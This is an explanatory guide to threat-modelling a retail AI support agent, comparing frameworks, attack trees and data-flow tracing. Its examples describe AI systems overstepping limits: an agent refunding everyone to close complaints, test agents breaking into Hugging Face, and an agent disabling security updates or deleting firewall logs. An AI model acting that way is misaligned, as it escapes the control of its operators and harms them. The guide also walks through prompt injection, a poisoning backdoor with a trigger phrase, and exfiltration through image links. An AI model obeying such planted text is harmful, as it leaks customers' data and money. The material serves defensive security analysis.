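The shop's analyst can use layers 4 to 6 to find things the diagram leaves out. The other layers overlap more than their names suggest. Data poisoning and model copying each appear in layers 1 and 2, and again in layer 6 in versions for security agents. Huang lists 50 threats across the layers, 13 of them in layer 7. Several of those 13 concern marketplaces where companies list, rate and price agents, so they don't apply to a shop with one agent.

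MAESTRO also partly solves the problem of STRIDE splitting a single attack across several rows. After going through the layers one at a time, the analyst looks for threats that cross them. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure at layer 4 and plants data in the agent's store at layer 2, which poisons the next version of the model at layer 1. Huang lists five types of cross-layer threat but gives no rule for deriving a chain of threats from the individual entries. His post does not test the method, although a later study applied it to a payment protocol.

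*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller change to STRIDE, adding a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, unsafe use of tools, subversion of the model's reasoning and "context poisoning" (planting false material in an agent's memory or working context). For the shop, the new prompt would be "Agent program, agent-specific attacks", which leads directly to the email refund. The category fits awkwardly with the other six because it describes a type of target rather than a violated security property, and the email refund could still go under elevation of privilege.

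Bandara and colleagues also built software that applies the seven categories automatically. Several image-reading models examine a system diagram and propose threats, and a language model combines the proposals into one threat model. The team fine-tuned the image-reading models on about 1,200 synthetic records and set aside a sixth of them for testing. They report neither precision (the share of proposed threats that are real) nor recall (the share of real threats that the software proposes). They show error curves from training, which they say contain signs of overfitting, and a few sample outputs. In one sample, a model found one threat before fine-tuning and three afterwards. This evidence is too little to support their claim that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy, but an analyst can use the extra category without the software.

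### Nine degrees of access to an asset

A label such as "tampering" does not distinguish a customer who adds one ticket to the archive from an administrator who can rewrite all of it. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, written at the chipmaker Intel, propose a scale that does. They begin with eight types of asset:

- **Inputs:** everything the model processes, including instructions, emails and retrieved passages.
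- **Outputs:** replies and requests for action.
- **Output details:** additional information about an output, such as a confidence score.
- **Datasets:** data for training, validation or retrieval.
- **Model parameters:** the weights, their updates during training, and the intermediate values that the model computes during inference.
- **Validation or monitoring criteria:** the standards that data or a model must meet.
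- **Validation or monitoring results:** the findings, which could show an attacker where the model is weak.
- **Hyperparameters:** settings for the model, its data or its training, such as how quickly the weights change.

For each asset, the analyst records what an adversary could do to it. The authors call this a capability, and they include reading as well as writing. Confidentiality and integrity each become four capabilities, and availability stays as one. The ticket archive gives an example of each:

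| Capability | Meaning | Example with the ticket archive |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | An administrator downloads every ticket |
| Partially inspect | Read a subset | A clerk can open this week's tickets |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer properties from the asset's use or effects | A customer gets the model to repeat a detail from someone else's ticket |
| Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses the asset | Someone sees in a log that the fine-tuning job has read the archive |
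| Make arbitrary changes | Change anything without constraint | An administrator rewrites old tickets |
| Make limited changes | Change a subset, or change it under constraints | A clerk edits tickets that a colleague will check |
| Influence | Affect the asset indirectly | The help-article author changes an article, which changes the replies that enter the archive |
| Contribute | Add data without being able to read the asset | A customer sends an email |
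| Withhold | Prevent access | Someone deletes the archive before the monthly fine-tuning |

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider "contribute" especially damaging for AI because it is enough for prompt injection and some poisoning attacks. Ordinary permission checks often miss it because, for example, a customer's words can end up in an archive that the customer has no access to.

Under the deliberately cautious rules, strong capabilities include weaker ones, so someone who can make arbitrary changes can also inspect, influence and delete. The analyst therefore only needs to record the strongest capabilities.

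Two rules describe how access spreads. The first is that a capability over part of an asset gives a capability over the whole, though usually a weaker one. In the paper's example, a dataset D combines data from two sources, D₁ and D₂. An adversary controls D₁, but people inspect the data when they label it, so the adversary must keep any changes inconspicuous. Their capability over D₁ is therefore "make limited changes". They have no access to D₂, which comes from a trusted source. Their capability over D as a whole is "contribute", because they can add harmful data without seeing the rest, and this is enough to poison the training.

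The second rule is that someone with a capability over one asset also has a capability, again usually a weaker one, over the assets that depend on it. Someone who can make arbitrary changes to a training dataset can influence the model, and someone who can make arbitrary changes to an input can influence the output. When one model's output becomes another's input, access passes between the models in the same way.

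### Tracing the planted tickets through the archive

To a customer who plants tickets, the archive has three parts:

- **Their own emails.** They can make arbitrary changes, because the shop's diagram includes nobody who reviews tickets before fine-tuning.
- **The agent's replies to them.** They can inspect these, and can influence them because the output depends on the input.
- **Everyone else's tickets.** They have no direct access.

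The customer can contribute to the archive, which affects the new weights. The customer can therefore influence how the model responds to the odd phrase and, through the model's outputs, influence refunds. The analyst reaches the order database by following these dependencies, without having to recognise that four separate STRIDE rows describe one attack.

The same steps reveal a threat outside the five reference threats. A model partly memorises its training data, so anyone who can question the agent can indirectly inspect the archive, which contains other customers' orders and complaints. The steps also show that fine-tuning only needs to read the archive, so the shop can take the simple precaution of denying the job permission to write to it. An intruder who took over the job could then ruin the next set of weights but could not alter the tickets.

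An attack is possible, and therefore in scope, if each of its minimum requirements is met by at least one of these recorded capabilities. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give two requirements for a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger like the one in the planted tickets: "contribute" over the training dataset and "make limited changes" over the model's inputs. The attacker needs both, because a planted trigger is useless if they can't later submit it.

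The comparison needs judgement, however, because these requirements come from an analysis of an image classifier, where an attacker submits a complete image. In the shop, the customer's email is only one part of the text that reaches the model, so by the first rule the customer can only "contribute" to the input. "Contribute" is weaker than "make limited changes", and a program that compared the two literally would wrongly rule out the attack. The phrase only has to appear somewhere in the input, so the requirement for a language model should be "contribute". The published procedure also does not check that one adversary holds all the capabilities an attack needs. The analyst should therefore keep a separate list for each kind of adversary, as the paper's text recommends.

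### The argument over scale

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues present their method as an alternative to checking attacks one at a time. A defender using a catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques against AI systems, checks whether each step of an attack is possible in their product, and has to examine the product again when researchers publish a new attack. With an asset inventory, the defender analyses the product once. For a new attack, someone writes down the capabilities it requires, and the defender compares them with the existing list. These requirements don't depend on the product, so many organisations could share them.

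The method is also expected to help specialists work together. A hardware engineer may know that a certain fault lets an attacker briefly alter weights during inference, but not what an attacker could do with that. If the engineer records the capability, a colleague or a program can match it to attacks. Similarly, a company that buys a model cannot search the supplier's systems for vulnerabilities, but it can record what it assumes an adversary could have done to the model before delivery, and why. Its reasons might include the supplier's reputation, records of the model's origin and outside research on the model. Another company that buys the same model could reuse these assumptions if the reasons still hold.

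The main objection is the amount of work. The shop has at least five kinds of possible adversary: customers, the help-article author, the supplier, staff and outsiders. Pairing these with eight asset types gives 40 combinations, and the paper calls for separate analyses of data collection, training and deployment, making as many as 120. Some can be dropped because the asset is absent at that stage, but each of the rest requires a judgement about access, which usually takes longer than considering a STRIDE prompt. The inventory also goes out of date when the shop changes the system, so reusing it saves effort only if new attacks appear more often than the product changes. A small team that alters its agent every week may not benefit.

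The inventory also does not show which threats matter, because a capability describes how far someone's access reaches, not how likely they are to use it or how much the shop would lose. The method's yes-or-no result can also hide an improvement. If the shop hired someone to review tickets before fine-tuning, a customer could make only limited changes to their own emails but could still contribute to the archive. The backdoor would be harder to carry out but would remain in scope. Money is not among the eight asset types, so the analyst has to add what a manipulated output would cost.

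The evidence for the method consists of worked cases. In one, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues analyse a company's document search system and conclude that clever prompts might get past the filter around its language model. An experienced engineer might have guessed this without an inventory. For most assets in that case they write only "read" or "write", and they add "execute", which is not one of the nine capabilities on their scale. If they do not use the full scale on their own example, other teams will probably simplify it too. They conclude that defenders benefit most from combining an asset inventory with attack-by-attack analysis, and do not recommend relying on the inventory alone.

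### What the lists add for the five reference threats

The table shows the closest entry in each list. A dash means that the list adds nothing specific to what plain STRIDE offers.

| Reference threat | Berryville top ten | STRIDE-AI | MAESTRO | ASTRIDE's new category | Intel asset method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email refund | Adversarial examples (loosely) | Model evasion (loosely) | Agent tool misuse | Prompt injection | Contribute to inputs, influence outputs |
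| Planted tickets | Data poisoning | Tampering with labelled data | Data poisoning, backdoors | — | Contribute to a dataset, then submit the trigger |
| Copied model | — | Disclosure of model parameters | Model stealing | — | Indirectly inspect parameters |
| Swapped weights | Compromised base model (loosely) | Tampering with a trained model | Data tampering (loosely) | — | Make arbitrary changes to parameters |
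| Mass refunds | Design flaws (loosely) | Failure of a deployed model | — | — | — |

The lists help most with the planted tickets and the copied model, for which STRIDE's prompts suggest only a break-in or a stolen file. Mauri and Damiani's tables include inserting items into training data and extracting a model's parameters by querying it, so an analyst who has never heard of either attack can find both by reading the row for each asset. The lists aren't needed for the swapped weights, which an analyst can already find with STRIDE.

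For the email refund, the age of the list matters. Mauri and Damiani's tables from 2022 do not mention prompt injection, so their closest entry is the older idea of evading a classifier. Bandara and colleagues name prompt injection. Huang mentions it outside the seven layers, as a way for users to get past a chatbot's safety filters. The better match in his framework is misuse of an agent's tools.

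The mass refunds remain the hardest to find. Huang describes unpredictable agents as a weakness of older methods, but none of his layers has an entry for an agent that makes an expensive mistake. The asset method begins with an adversary, so it doesn't cover threats without one. Mauri and Damiani's questions lead a team to the threat, but the team must then give it a STRIDE label. The best fit under their definition of availability is denial of service, and few people would look there for several hundred refunds that went through successfully.

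## Working back from what an attacker wants

An analyst can also start from a harmful outcome and work back to the parts of the system that make it possible. The usual tool is an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), Schneier, Salter and Moore popularised attack trees, which developed from the "threat logic trees" that Weiss proposed.

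An attack tree keeps together the steps of an attack that a component-by-component list would scatter. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Christian Schneider, 2026) describes an office assistant whose email intake, document retrieval, planning and tools each pass a STRIDE review. A stranger's email can still travel through all four and make the assistant send out private data, with every part working as designed. Schneider bases the argument on his own security reviews and on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot, and did not test the two methods side by side. He recommends drawing trees for the riskiest paths only.

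### Opening a safe

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method using a safe. The goal, opening the safe, is the root of the tree. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange a faulty installation beforehand. Any of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the burglar must listen to the owner and get the owner to say the combination. A step the analyst does not break down further is a leaf.

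An attack is a set of leaves that the attacker carries out. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) gives a formal rule for whether it succeeds. For a node v and an attack A, f(v, A) is 1 if the attack achieves v, and 0 if it does not:

- If v is a leaf, f(v, A) = 1 when v is in A.
- If v is an OR node, f(v, A) = 1 when f(u, A) = 1 for at least one child u.
- If v is an AND node, f(v, A) = 1 when f(u, A) = 1 for every child u.

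An attack is minimal if it succeeds but would fail if any one of its leaves were removed. Under this rule, adding leaves to a successful attack never makes it fail, so the analyst only has to consider the minimal attacks.

The analyst can also give each leaf a value, such as its cost to the attacker, and work upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs the sum of its children. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, raising the bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the burglar can hire someone to make threats instead. The result also depends on the attacker, since graduate students are unlikely to bribe anyone but organised criminals may.

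Schneier's larger example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. His tree shows several ways to read a message that are easier than breaking the encryption, such as recording what the victim types. People worried about the length of PGP's encryption keys, but a longer key doesn't prevent these attacks.

### A tree for false refunds

For a machine learning system, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the threat sources.
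2. State the outcome in one sentence. This is the root.
3. Split the outcome into steps, and mark each split as AND or OR.
4. Attach each leaf to a real part of the system.
5. Estimate how costly or how likely each leaf is.
6. Find the cheapest cut, which is the cheapest set of leaves to block so that every attack fails.

The shop could begin with dishonest customers, staff and the help-article author as its threat sources, and "take money through false refunds" as the outcome. In his book chapter *Attack Trees*, which has the same title as Schneier's article, Shostack (2014) warns that outlines often leave readers unsure whether the lines are alternatives or joint requirements. The outline below therefore states which they are. The costs to the attacker are invented.

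- Take money through false refunds: **either of**
  - Get the agent to pay: **both of**
    - Get the model to request a refund the shop does not owe: **any one of**
      - A. Claim falsely that a parcel never came (flow 1, $5)
      - B. Hide instructions in an email (flow 1, $20)
      - C. Hide instructions in a help article (flow 17, $300)
      - Use a planted trigger: **all of**
        - D. Get tickets with an odd phrase into the archive (flow 11, $200)
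        - E. Wait for the fine-tuning job to train on them (flow 12, $0)
        - F. Email the phrase (flow 1, $5)
      - G. Swap the weights for ones that grant any request, then ask (model registry, $6,000)
    - H. Have the agent program pay without a further check (flow 9, $0)
  - I. Log in to the order database and enter a refund (order database, $5,000)

The tree has six minimal attacks: AH, BH, CH, DEFH, GH and I. The cheapest is AH, an ordinary lie about a parcel, at $5. If checking claims against the carrier's delivery records raises the cost of A to $100, the cheapest attack becomes BH, the hidden instructions, at $20. A team that had started by hardening the model against prompt injection would have left the $5 attack open.

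Every cut has to include I, because I is an attack on its own. To stop the other five attacks, the shop can block H, or it can block A, B, C and G plus one step of the planted trigger. The second option would need a complete defence against hidden instructions, which nobody has. Blocking H means a request from the model is no longer enough to move money. For example, the agent program could compare each refund with the order and the carrier's records, and pass anything unusual to a person. Blocking I means restricting who can log in to the database.

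The cut with the fewest leaves is not always the cheapest. The shop could block H by having staff approve every refund, which is easy to program but costs wages every day. A cut is also only as effective as its controls. A customer who lies convincingly might get past both the carrier's records and the staff, so the check at H makes attack AH harder but doesn't rule it out.

Drawing trees takes time and skill. Schneier suggests giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this, possibly over several months. Shostack reports that a team analysing American elections failed to organise its threats into trees in a facilitated group, and that individuals then did it. He concludes that the work may need one person or a very close-knit team.

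Software can produce a first draft of an attack tree. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program from Amazon Web Services that uses language models to read a system's source code and draw attack trees, with each leaf tied to a real component. On seven sample applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and about 240 attack steps per application. Other language models scored the quality of its threats, trees and mitigations, and the average scores were between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is "acceptable" and 0.75 is "good". Leo and colleagues expect a human expert to review the trees before anyone relies on them.

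### Rating a tree with MATRA

MATRA, the method that Van hamme and colleagues designed for agents, uses ratings of low, moderate and high instead of prices. It begins with impact:

1. The analyst draws a data flow diagram, lists the assets, and keeps only the threat sources that have a credible motive and a way in. Accidents go through a separate route.
2. The system's owners rate the impact of losing each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. "Low" means a quick recovery, and "high" means a long one or none. Each distinct bad outcome becomes the root of a tree.
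3. The analyst splits the root into objectives that must all succeed. Under each objective go the techniques that could achieve it, and under each technique its vectors, which are the specific places where someone could use it. "Hidden instructions" is a technique, and "hidden instructions in a support email" is a vector.
4. For each vector, the analyst compares the attacker's capability with the skill required, judges how likely the vector is to succeed against existing controls, and combines the two ratings using a table.
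5. An objective gets the rating of its likeliest vector, because an attacker will take the easiest path. The whole scenario gets the rating of its least likely objective, because every objective must succeed.
6. Risk is likelihood times impact.

Likelihood and impact are each rated low, moderate or high, scored as 1, 2 and 3. Each objective gets the likelihood of its most likely vector, and the scenario gets the likelihood of its least likely objective. If ℓᵢⱼ is the likelihood of vector j under objective i, the scenario's likelihood is L = minᵢ maxⱼ ℓᵢⱼ. The risk is R = L × I, where I is the impact, and it ranges from 1 to 9.

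Van hamme and colleagues apply this approach to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In their scenario, a developer who single-handedly runs a booking platform lets the agent answer customer email, run commands and query the customer database. They derive nine bad outcomes and rate eight as high impact. A malicious customer who wants to steal customer records has two objectives, to manipulate the model and to get the data out.

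| Controls | Manipulate the model | Get the data out | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | High | 9 |
| Network sandbox | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, restricted outgoing email and cleaned replies | High | Low | High | 3 |

The sandbox runs the agent's commands in a container with no network access, so a command can no longer upload the records. But the agent can still email them, because the email tool runs outside the container. It can also reply to the developer on Telegram, a messaging app, with an image link whose web address contains the stolen data. The app fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker. The highest rating under "get the data out" is still high because these two channels remain open.

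To reach 3, the developer limits who the agent can email and strips suspicious links from its replies. The injection is still as likely as before, so the improvement comes entirely from the second objective. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that limiting what an agent can do is more effective than trying to filter what it reads.

The last rating may be optimistic, because the attacker is a customer and a support agent has to be able to email customers. If the list of permitted recipients includes everyone who writes in, the agent could put the stolen records in an ordinary reply, which would contain no link to strip. The shop would need another control, such as letting the agent program fetch only the sender's own orders.

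### Two routes at 0.3 each

Taking the maximum over attack vectors can understate the risk. Suppose an attacker has two independent vectors for the same objective, and each succeeds with probability 0.3. The maximum is 0.3, but the probability that at least one succeeds if the attacker tries both is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. With three such vectors, it is about 0.66.

The maximum is correct for an attacker who picks one route and tries it once. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes Yager's model of such an attacker, who chooses the action most likely to succeed. A customer who emails the shop has little reason to stop at one attempt. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) notes that attempting additional steps typically raises the probability of reaching the node above them. Repeating an attempt has the same effect as adding routes, and five independent attempts, each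 with a 0.3 chance of success, succeed at least once about 83 per cent of the time.

The figure of 0.51 is correct only if the two attacks succeed or fail independently. Hidden instructions in an email and in a help article both reach the same model, so a model that resists one may resist the other. If the two attacks always succeed or fail together, the figure is 0.3, and if they are partly linked, it is between 0.3 and 0.51.

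Taking the minimum across objectives instead overstates the chance of success. If two independent steps each succeed half the time, both succeed a quarter of the time, but the minimum is one half. A score could therefore be too low for a scenario with many routes and too high for one with many steps, which makes it risky to compare the two.

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They recommend also looking at the "full attack surface", meaning every feasible vector and not just the easiest. This matters when a team is deciding whether to add a control. In the example with two routes, closing one lowers the true probability from 0.51 to 0.3, but the maximum stays at 0.3. The sandbox also closes a real channel but leaves the score at 9, so a team that looked only at the score might leave it out.

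### Goals that nobody lists

The analyst's choice of roots determines which attacks can appear in the trees, and Shostack warns that without the right set an analyst could miss entire groups of attacks. It is also hard to tell when a tree is finished, because there is no way to know how many branches a node should have.

Existing trees can help. Shostack reproduces one from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that shows how insiders commit financial fraud, including through false refunds, fictitious suppliers and employees who exist only on the payroll. The shop could use it to identify the risk of its own staff issuing false refunds, but not the risk of someone copying a model. For other goals, the shop could look at published lists such as NIST's attacker objectives or the tactics in MITRE ATLAS.

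A list of what human attackers want also leaves out accidents. The election team avoided this by giving "experience technical failure" its own tree, alongside trees for insider attacks and attacks on voting equipment. The shop can do it by rewording the root. "Take money through false refunds" needs a thief, but "the shop pays refunds it does not owe" also covers honest mistakes. The tree then gains another leaf beside A, B and C:

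- J. The model misreads a help article and requests refunds (flow 6)

A check at H blocks this leaf as well, because the check does not depend on why the model asked.

MATRA handles accidents with a similar tree, in which "unexpected model behaviour" replaces "manipulate the model". There is no attacker skill to assess, so the analyst estimates how likely the behaviour is to occur by itself. For the faulty database command, Van hamme and colleagues rate the model's mistake as moderately likely and the damaging write as highly likely, since nothing prevents it. The lower of the two likelihoods is moderate and the impact is high, which gives a risk of 6. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers the risk to 3.

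These scores depend on a debatable choice of impact rating. Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental damage to the database as moderate in impact, but each scenario takes the highest rating from any threat source, and an attacker could do more harm. With the rating for accidental damage, the scores would be 4 and 2. The shop cannot copy the read-only fix because its agent has to record refunds. It could instead use another control from the case study, in which a person confirms each change before it becomes permanent.

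An AI system can also cause harm by acting outside its authorisation, which is different from making a mistake. Suppose the shop tells its agent to close complaints quickly, and the agent starts refunding everyone because that closes complaints fastest. There is no attacker, and the model has not misread anything. In July 2026, test agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded from the incident that sandboxing alone should not be relied on to contain highly capable models.

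MATRA's accidental category would include such an agent, but its method of rating likelihood fits poorly because it ignores capability when rating accidents. That makes sense for a mistyped command, but an agent that looks for ways around a control is more like an attacker, since a more capable model will find more ways. An analyst could therefore rate the agent twice, once as a source of errors and once as an adversary with the agent's own skills and access.

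### How OpenAI sorts risks by outcome

OpenAI uses harmful outcomes to organise the risks of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to meet new legal requirements, has four categories:

- **Cyber offence:** helping people carry out large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** helping people cause attacks or accidents with such materials.
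- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting people's behaviour, for example in an election.
- **Loss of control:** people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The fourth category includes cases where the AI system is itself the source of the threat. It covers models that evade their developer's controls and models that autonomously do things that would be serious crimes if a person did them.

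The framework covers severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Every category except manipulation has tiers that describe what a model can do. In the lowest cyber tier, a model helps about as much as public resources do, or assists with known attack methods. A model in the highest tier can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and believes measures such as monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing the model beforehand. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

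Sorting risks by outcome helps a developer turn a finding into a decision. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* sets a threshold for cyber capability, called Critical. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, the company judged that its Astra model had met this threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI did not have to predict which systems an attacker would choose.

An organisation has to choose which outcomes to track, and OpenAI has changed its choices. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through rules on model behaviour and product use. Manipulation then became one of the four categories in the 2026 document. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging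 Face breach* that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework* again.

An engineer cannot tell from an outcome category which server, account or data flow to protect. OpenAI covers this in a separate security chapter on assets such as model weights, training data and customer data. Its protections for unreleased weights include encryption, detailed logs and a requirement that several people approve access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI arranges safeguards by stage of development and layer of protection, and relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training.

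The shop cannot use its supplier's framework as its own threat model. Several hundred mistaken refunds would total far less than $1 billion, and securing the supplier's copy of the weights does not protect the copy in the shop's registry.

### The five threats, and the replies that no leaf mentions

The email refund is leaf B, close to the leaf for an ordinary lie about a parcel. The shop can compare the two and see that one check would make both harder. The planted tickets take up leaves D, E and F, so anyone who reads that branch sees the whole attack. But the tree only contains attacks that someone has thought of. An analyst who does not know about poisoning would not write this branch, which is why Van hamme and colleagues have analysts consult published catalogues as they build a tree.

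The swapped weights appear as G, but only as a way to obtain refunds. Someone might also replace the weights to make the agent insult customers, or copy them and sell them. Both attacks involve the model registry, but neither helps to obtain a refund. The mass refunds appear as J because of the reworded root.

The tree leaves out the copied model. Its ten leaves, counting J, include eight of the 28 elements on the shop's diagram. Some of the others, such as the model server, lie between two leaves, and any route through the model has to use that server. But no leaf includes flow 2, which carries replies to customers. A competitor copies the model by collecting those replies, and a malicious customer could receive other people's records in them.

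The analyst overlooks flow 2 because they work back from the attacker's goal. At each step they ask how someone could achieve it, and they examine only the parts of the system that come up as answers. STRIDE-per-element avoids this problem because the analyst examines every element, whether or not anyone has thought of a reason to attack it.

The shop can correct for this by marking every element named in a leaf, then asking what someone could gain from each unmarked element or what could go wrong there by accident. Flow 2 leads to two new roots, "copy the model" and "read other customers' records". Flow 16, which brings in the supplier's weights, adds a new way to reach the existing root, because the weights could already contain a hidden trigger when they arrive.

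## Starting from the places where untrusted data enters

An analyst who sorts threats by entry point starts with the data that outsiders can send and follows it through the system to see what it could affect. The reasoning is that nobody can attack a system without some way to interact with it, such as sending it data. An attack tree goes the other way, starting from an outcome and working back.

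### Attack surfaces and a method from 2004

A system's attack surface is the set of places where an attacker could send data in or get data out. Some of these places are indirect, such as a stored file that a stranger writes and the system reads later. Heumann, Keller and Tuerpe (2010) found few attempts to formalise the idea, the main exception being work by Howard, Pincus, Manadhata and Wing, who considered what an attacker could target or use, the channels that lead there and the access rights involved. Heumann and colleagues thought the resulting measure was slightly tailored to computers that offer services over a network. An administrator can shrink the attack surface of such a computer by switching off services nobody needs, but the shop needs its inbox and has to keep it open.

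OWASP's *Attack Surface Analysis Cheat Sheet* tells analysts to find entry points by going through the design documents and source code, looking for forms, cookies, files, databases, email and other messages. There can be thousands of entry points, so it suggests grouping them by function, for example as login pages, search functions or administrators' interfaces.

Swiderski and Snyder's book *Threat Modeling* (2004) organised the work around entry points, assets and trust levels. Shostack lists it among at least four versions of threat modelling that came from Microsoft between 2001 and 2006. OWASP, in its own version of the process, describes a trust level as the access rights that a system grants to someone outside it. In the shop, anyone with an email address can write to the mail gateway, but only the freelance author can submit an article and only the supplier can deliver base weights.

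During a security campaign in 2002, trainers taught Microsoft's developers to "trace every byte of data" through their code and to question every assumption about it, one of the trainers recalls in CODE Magazine's *Threat Modeling*.

### Following the data through the shop

The procedure has three steps:

1. List every input that an outsider can influence.
2. Follow each input forward along the data flows, through every program and store that handles it.
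3. Record each sensitive action or store it reaches, with the route, the delay and any check on the way.

For an agent, Schneider adds retrieved documents, tool responses and messages from other agents to the flows that cross the trust boundary, because all of these inputs can end up in the text the model works from. At each point on a route, he asks what could go wrong, what control would prevent it, and what would happen if that control failed.

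| Entry point | Route (flow numbers) | What it reaches | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | 1, 3, 7, 8, 9 | Refunds in the order database | Seconds |
| Customer's email | 1, 3, 7, 8, 4, 2 | Replies, which may contain order details | Seconds |
| Customer's email | 1, 11, 12, 13 | The model's weights | Up to a month |
| Help article | 17, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Refunds in the order database | Until a search finds the article |
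| Help article | 17, 6, 7, 8, 4, 11, 12, 13 | The model's weights | Up to a month after the agent uses it |
| Supplier's weights | 16, 15, 8, 9 | Refunds in the order database | Until the server loads them |
| Supplier's weights | 16, 14, 13 | Later versions of the weights | Until the next fine-tuning run |

Two of the reference threats enter through the customer's email. The email refund reaches the order database through the agent program within seconds, while the planted tickets reach the weights weeks later, through the ticket archive and the fine-tuning job. An analyst who has never heard of poisoning can find the planted tickets by asking where else the gateway sends email, whereas in the STRIDE analysis this attack was spread over four rows. The analyst does need to know that fine-tuning on a text can change how a model behaves.

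One help article can do more damage than one email because it enters every conversation in which a search finds it. Its content also reaches the weights through the archived replies that the agent based on it, a route that is easy to overlook.

The supplier's weights affect every answer as soon as the model server loads them. Each fine-tuning run starts from the current weights, so a trigger hidden in the supplier's file could survive into later versions.

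Following the flows also shows that nothing in the shop's diagram brings new orders into the order database. In a real shop the website would add them, and customers would type their own names, addresses and delivery notes. The agent program includes order details in the model's input, so an attacker could hide instructions in a delivery note and then email the shop about the order.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a similar attack that worked against Salesforce's agent software. Researchers put instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When a user later asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent gathered the email addresses of sales contacts and added them to an image URL, which sent them to the researchers' server.

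### A trace that reaches everything

The list of routes does not show which ones matter. Suppose an analyst marks a component as affected when any affected data enters it, and then marks everything the component sends out. If the analyst starts from the customer's email, fifteen of the shop's seventeen flows are marked, all except the supplier's weights and the author's articles. Starting from either the weights or the articles also marks fifteen. The result is correct, but it doesn't help the shop decide where to put a control.

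The analyst therefore needs to note how much control the outsider still has at each step. A customer controls the exact wording of part of the model's input. They have less control over the agent's search queries, which affect which articles come back but not what the articles contain. If the agent program looks up orders only by the sender's address, hidden instructions cannot make it look up anyone else's orders.

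Software can do some of this tracing. Taint analysis marks data from an untrusted source and follows the mark through a program's code. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes several tools that adapt it to agents. TaintP2X traces model-generated text towards sensitive operations, AgentFuzz searches for prompts that trigger a vulnerability of this kind, and Agent Audit also considers credentials, configuration and privileges. The paper argues that an analysis must find the sensitive operation and also establish how information reaches it and in what security context it runs. In the shop, for example, the line of code that records a refund could be the same whether or not a check comes before it. A tool that examines only the agent program would miss the route through the archive, because that route runs through a separate training job.

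### Ordinary questions, insiders and honest mistakes

The shop could inspect every email from the competitor who copies the model and find nothing suspicious, because the questions contain no hidden instructions. An analyst who traces where the replies go will at least remember that customers keep them. A limit on questions per sender would slow the copying, though the competitor could use many addresses.

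A staff member who swaps the weights in the registry starts inside the trust boundary, so tracing routes from outside will miss this threat. The analyst can include it by treating staff logins as entry points, which matches the cheat sheet's group for administrators' interfaces.

Instructions from staff can also be hostile. The Australian Signals Directorate, in guidance written with five agencies from allied countries, describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. An analyst who traced only messages from outside the organisation would not examine this request.

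The mass refunds involve no hostile input. If a badly worded help article causes them, the analyst may find the threat by following the article's route, provided they consider what an honest author could get wrong. If the model makes mistakes on its own, there is no particular input to follow. The agencies' guidance describes a comparable case, in which an agent tasked with maximising uptime disables security updates to avoid restarting the system.

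### The lethal trifecta

Tracing every route takes time. Two short rules from 2025 offer a quicker check for agents, based on combinations of properties.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent fetch the private data and send it out. The theft fails if any of the three is missing. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", does not think filters are an adequate substitute for removing one of the three, because a determined attacker will look for a way past even a filter advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks.

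The shop's agent has all three properties, since it looks up orders, reads strangers' emails and sends replies. A support agent has to receive and send email, so the practical choice is to restrict its access to private data, for example by letting the agent program fetch only the sender's own orders. Even then, fine-tuning may leave details from other customers' tickets in the model's weights, and a check on database access doesn't protect those details. Schneider applies the trifecta to each type of session as an additional check after drawing his attack trees.

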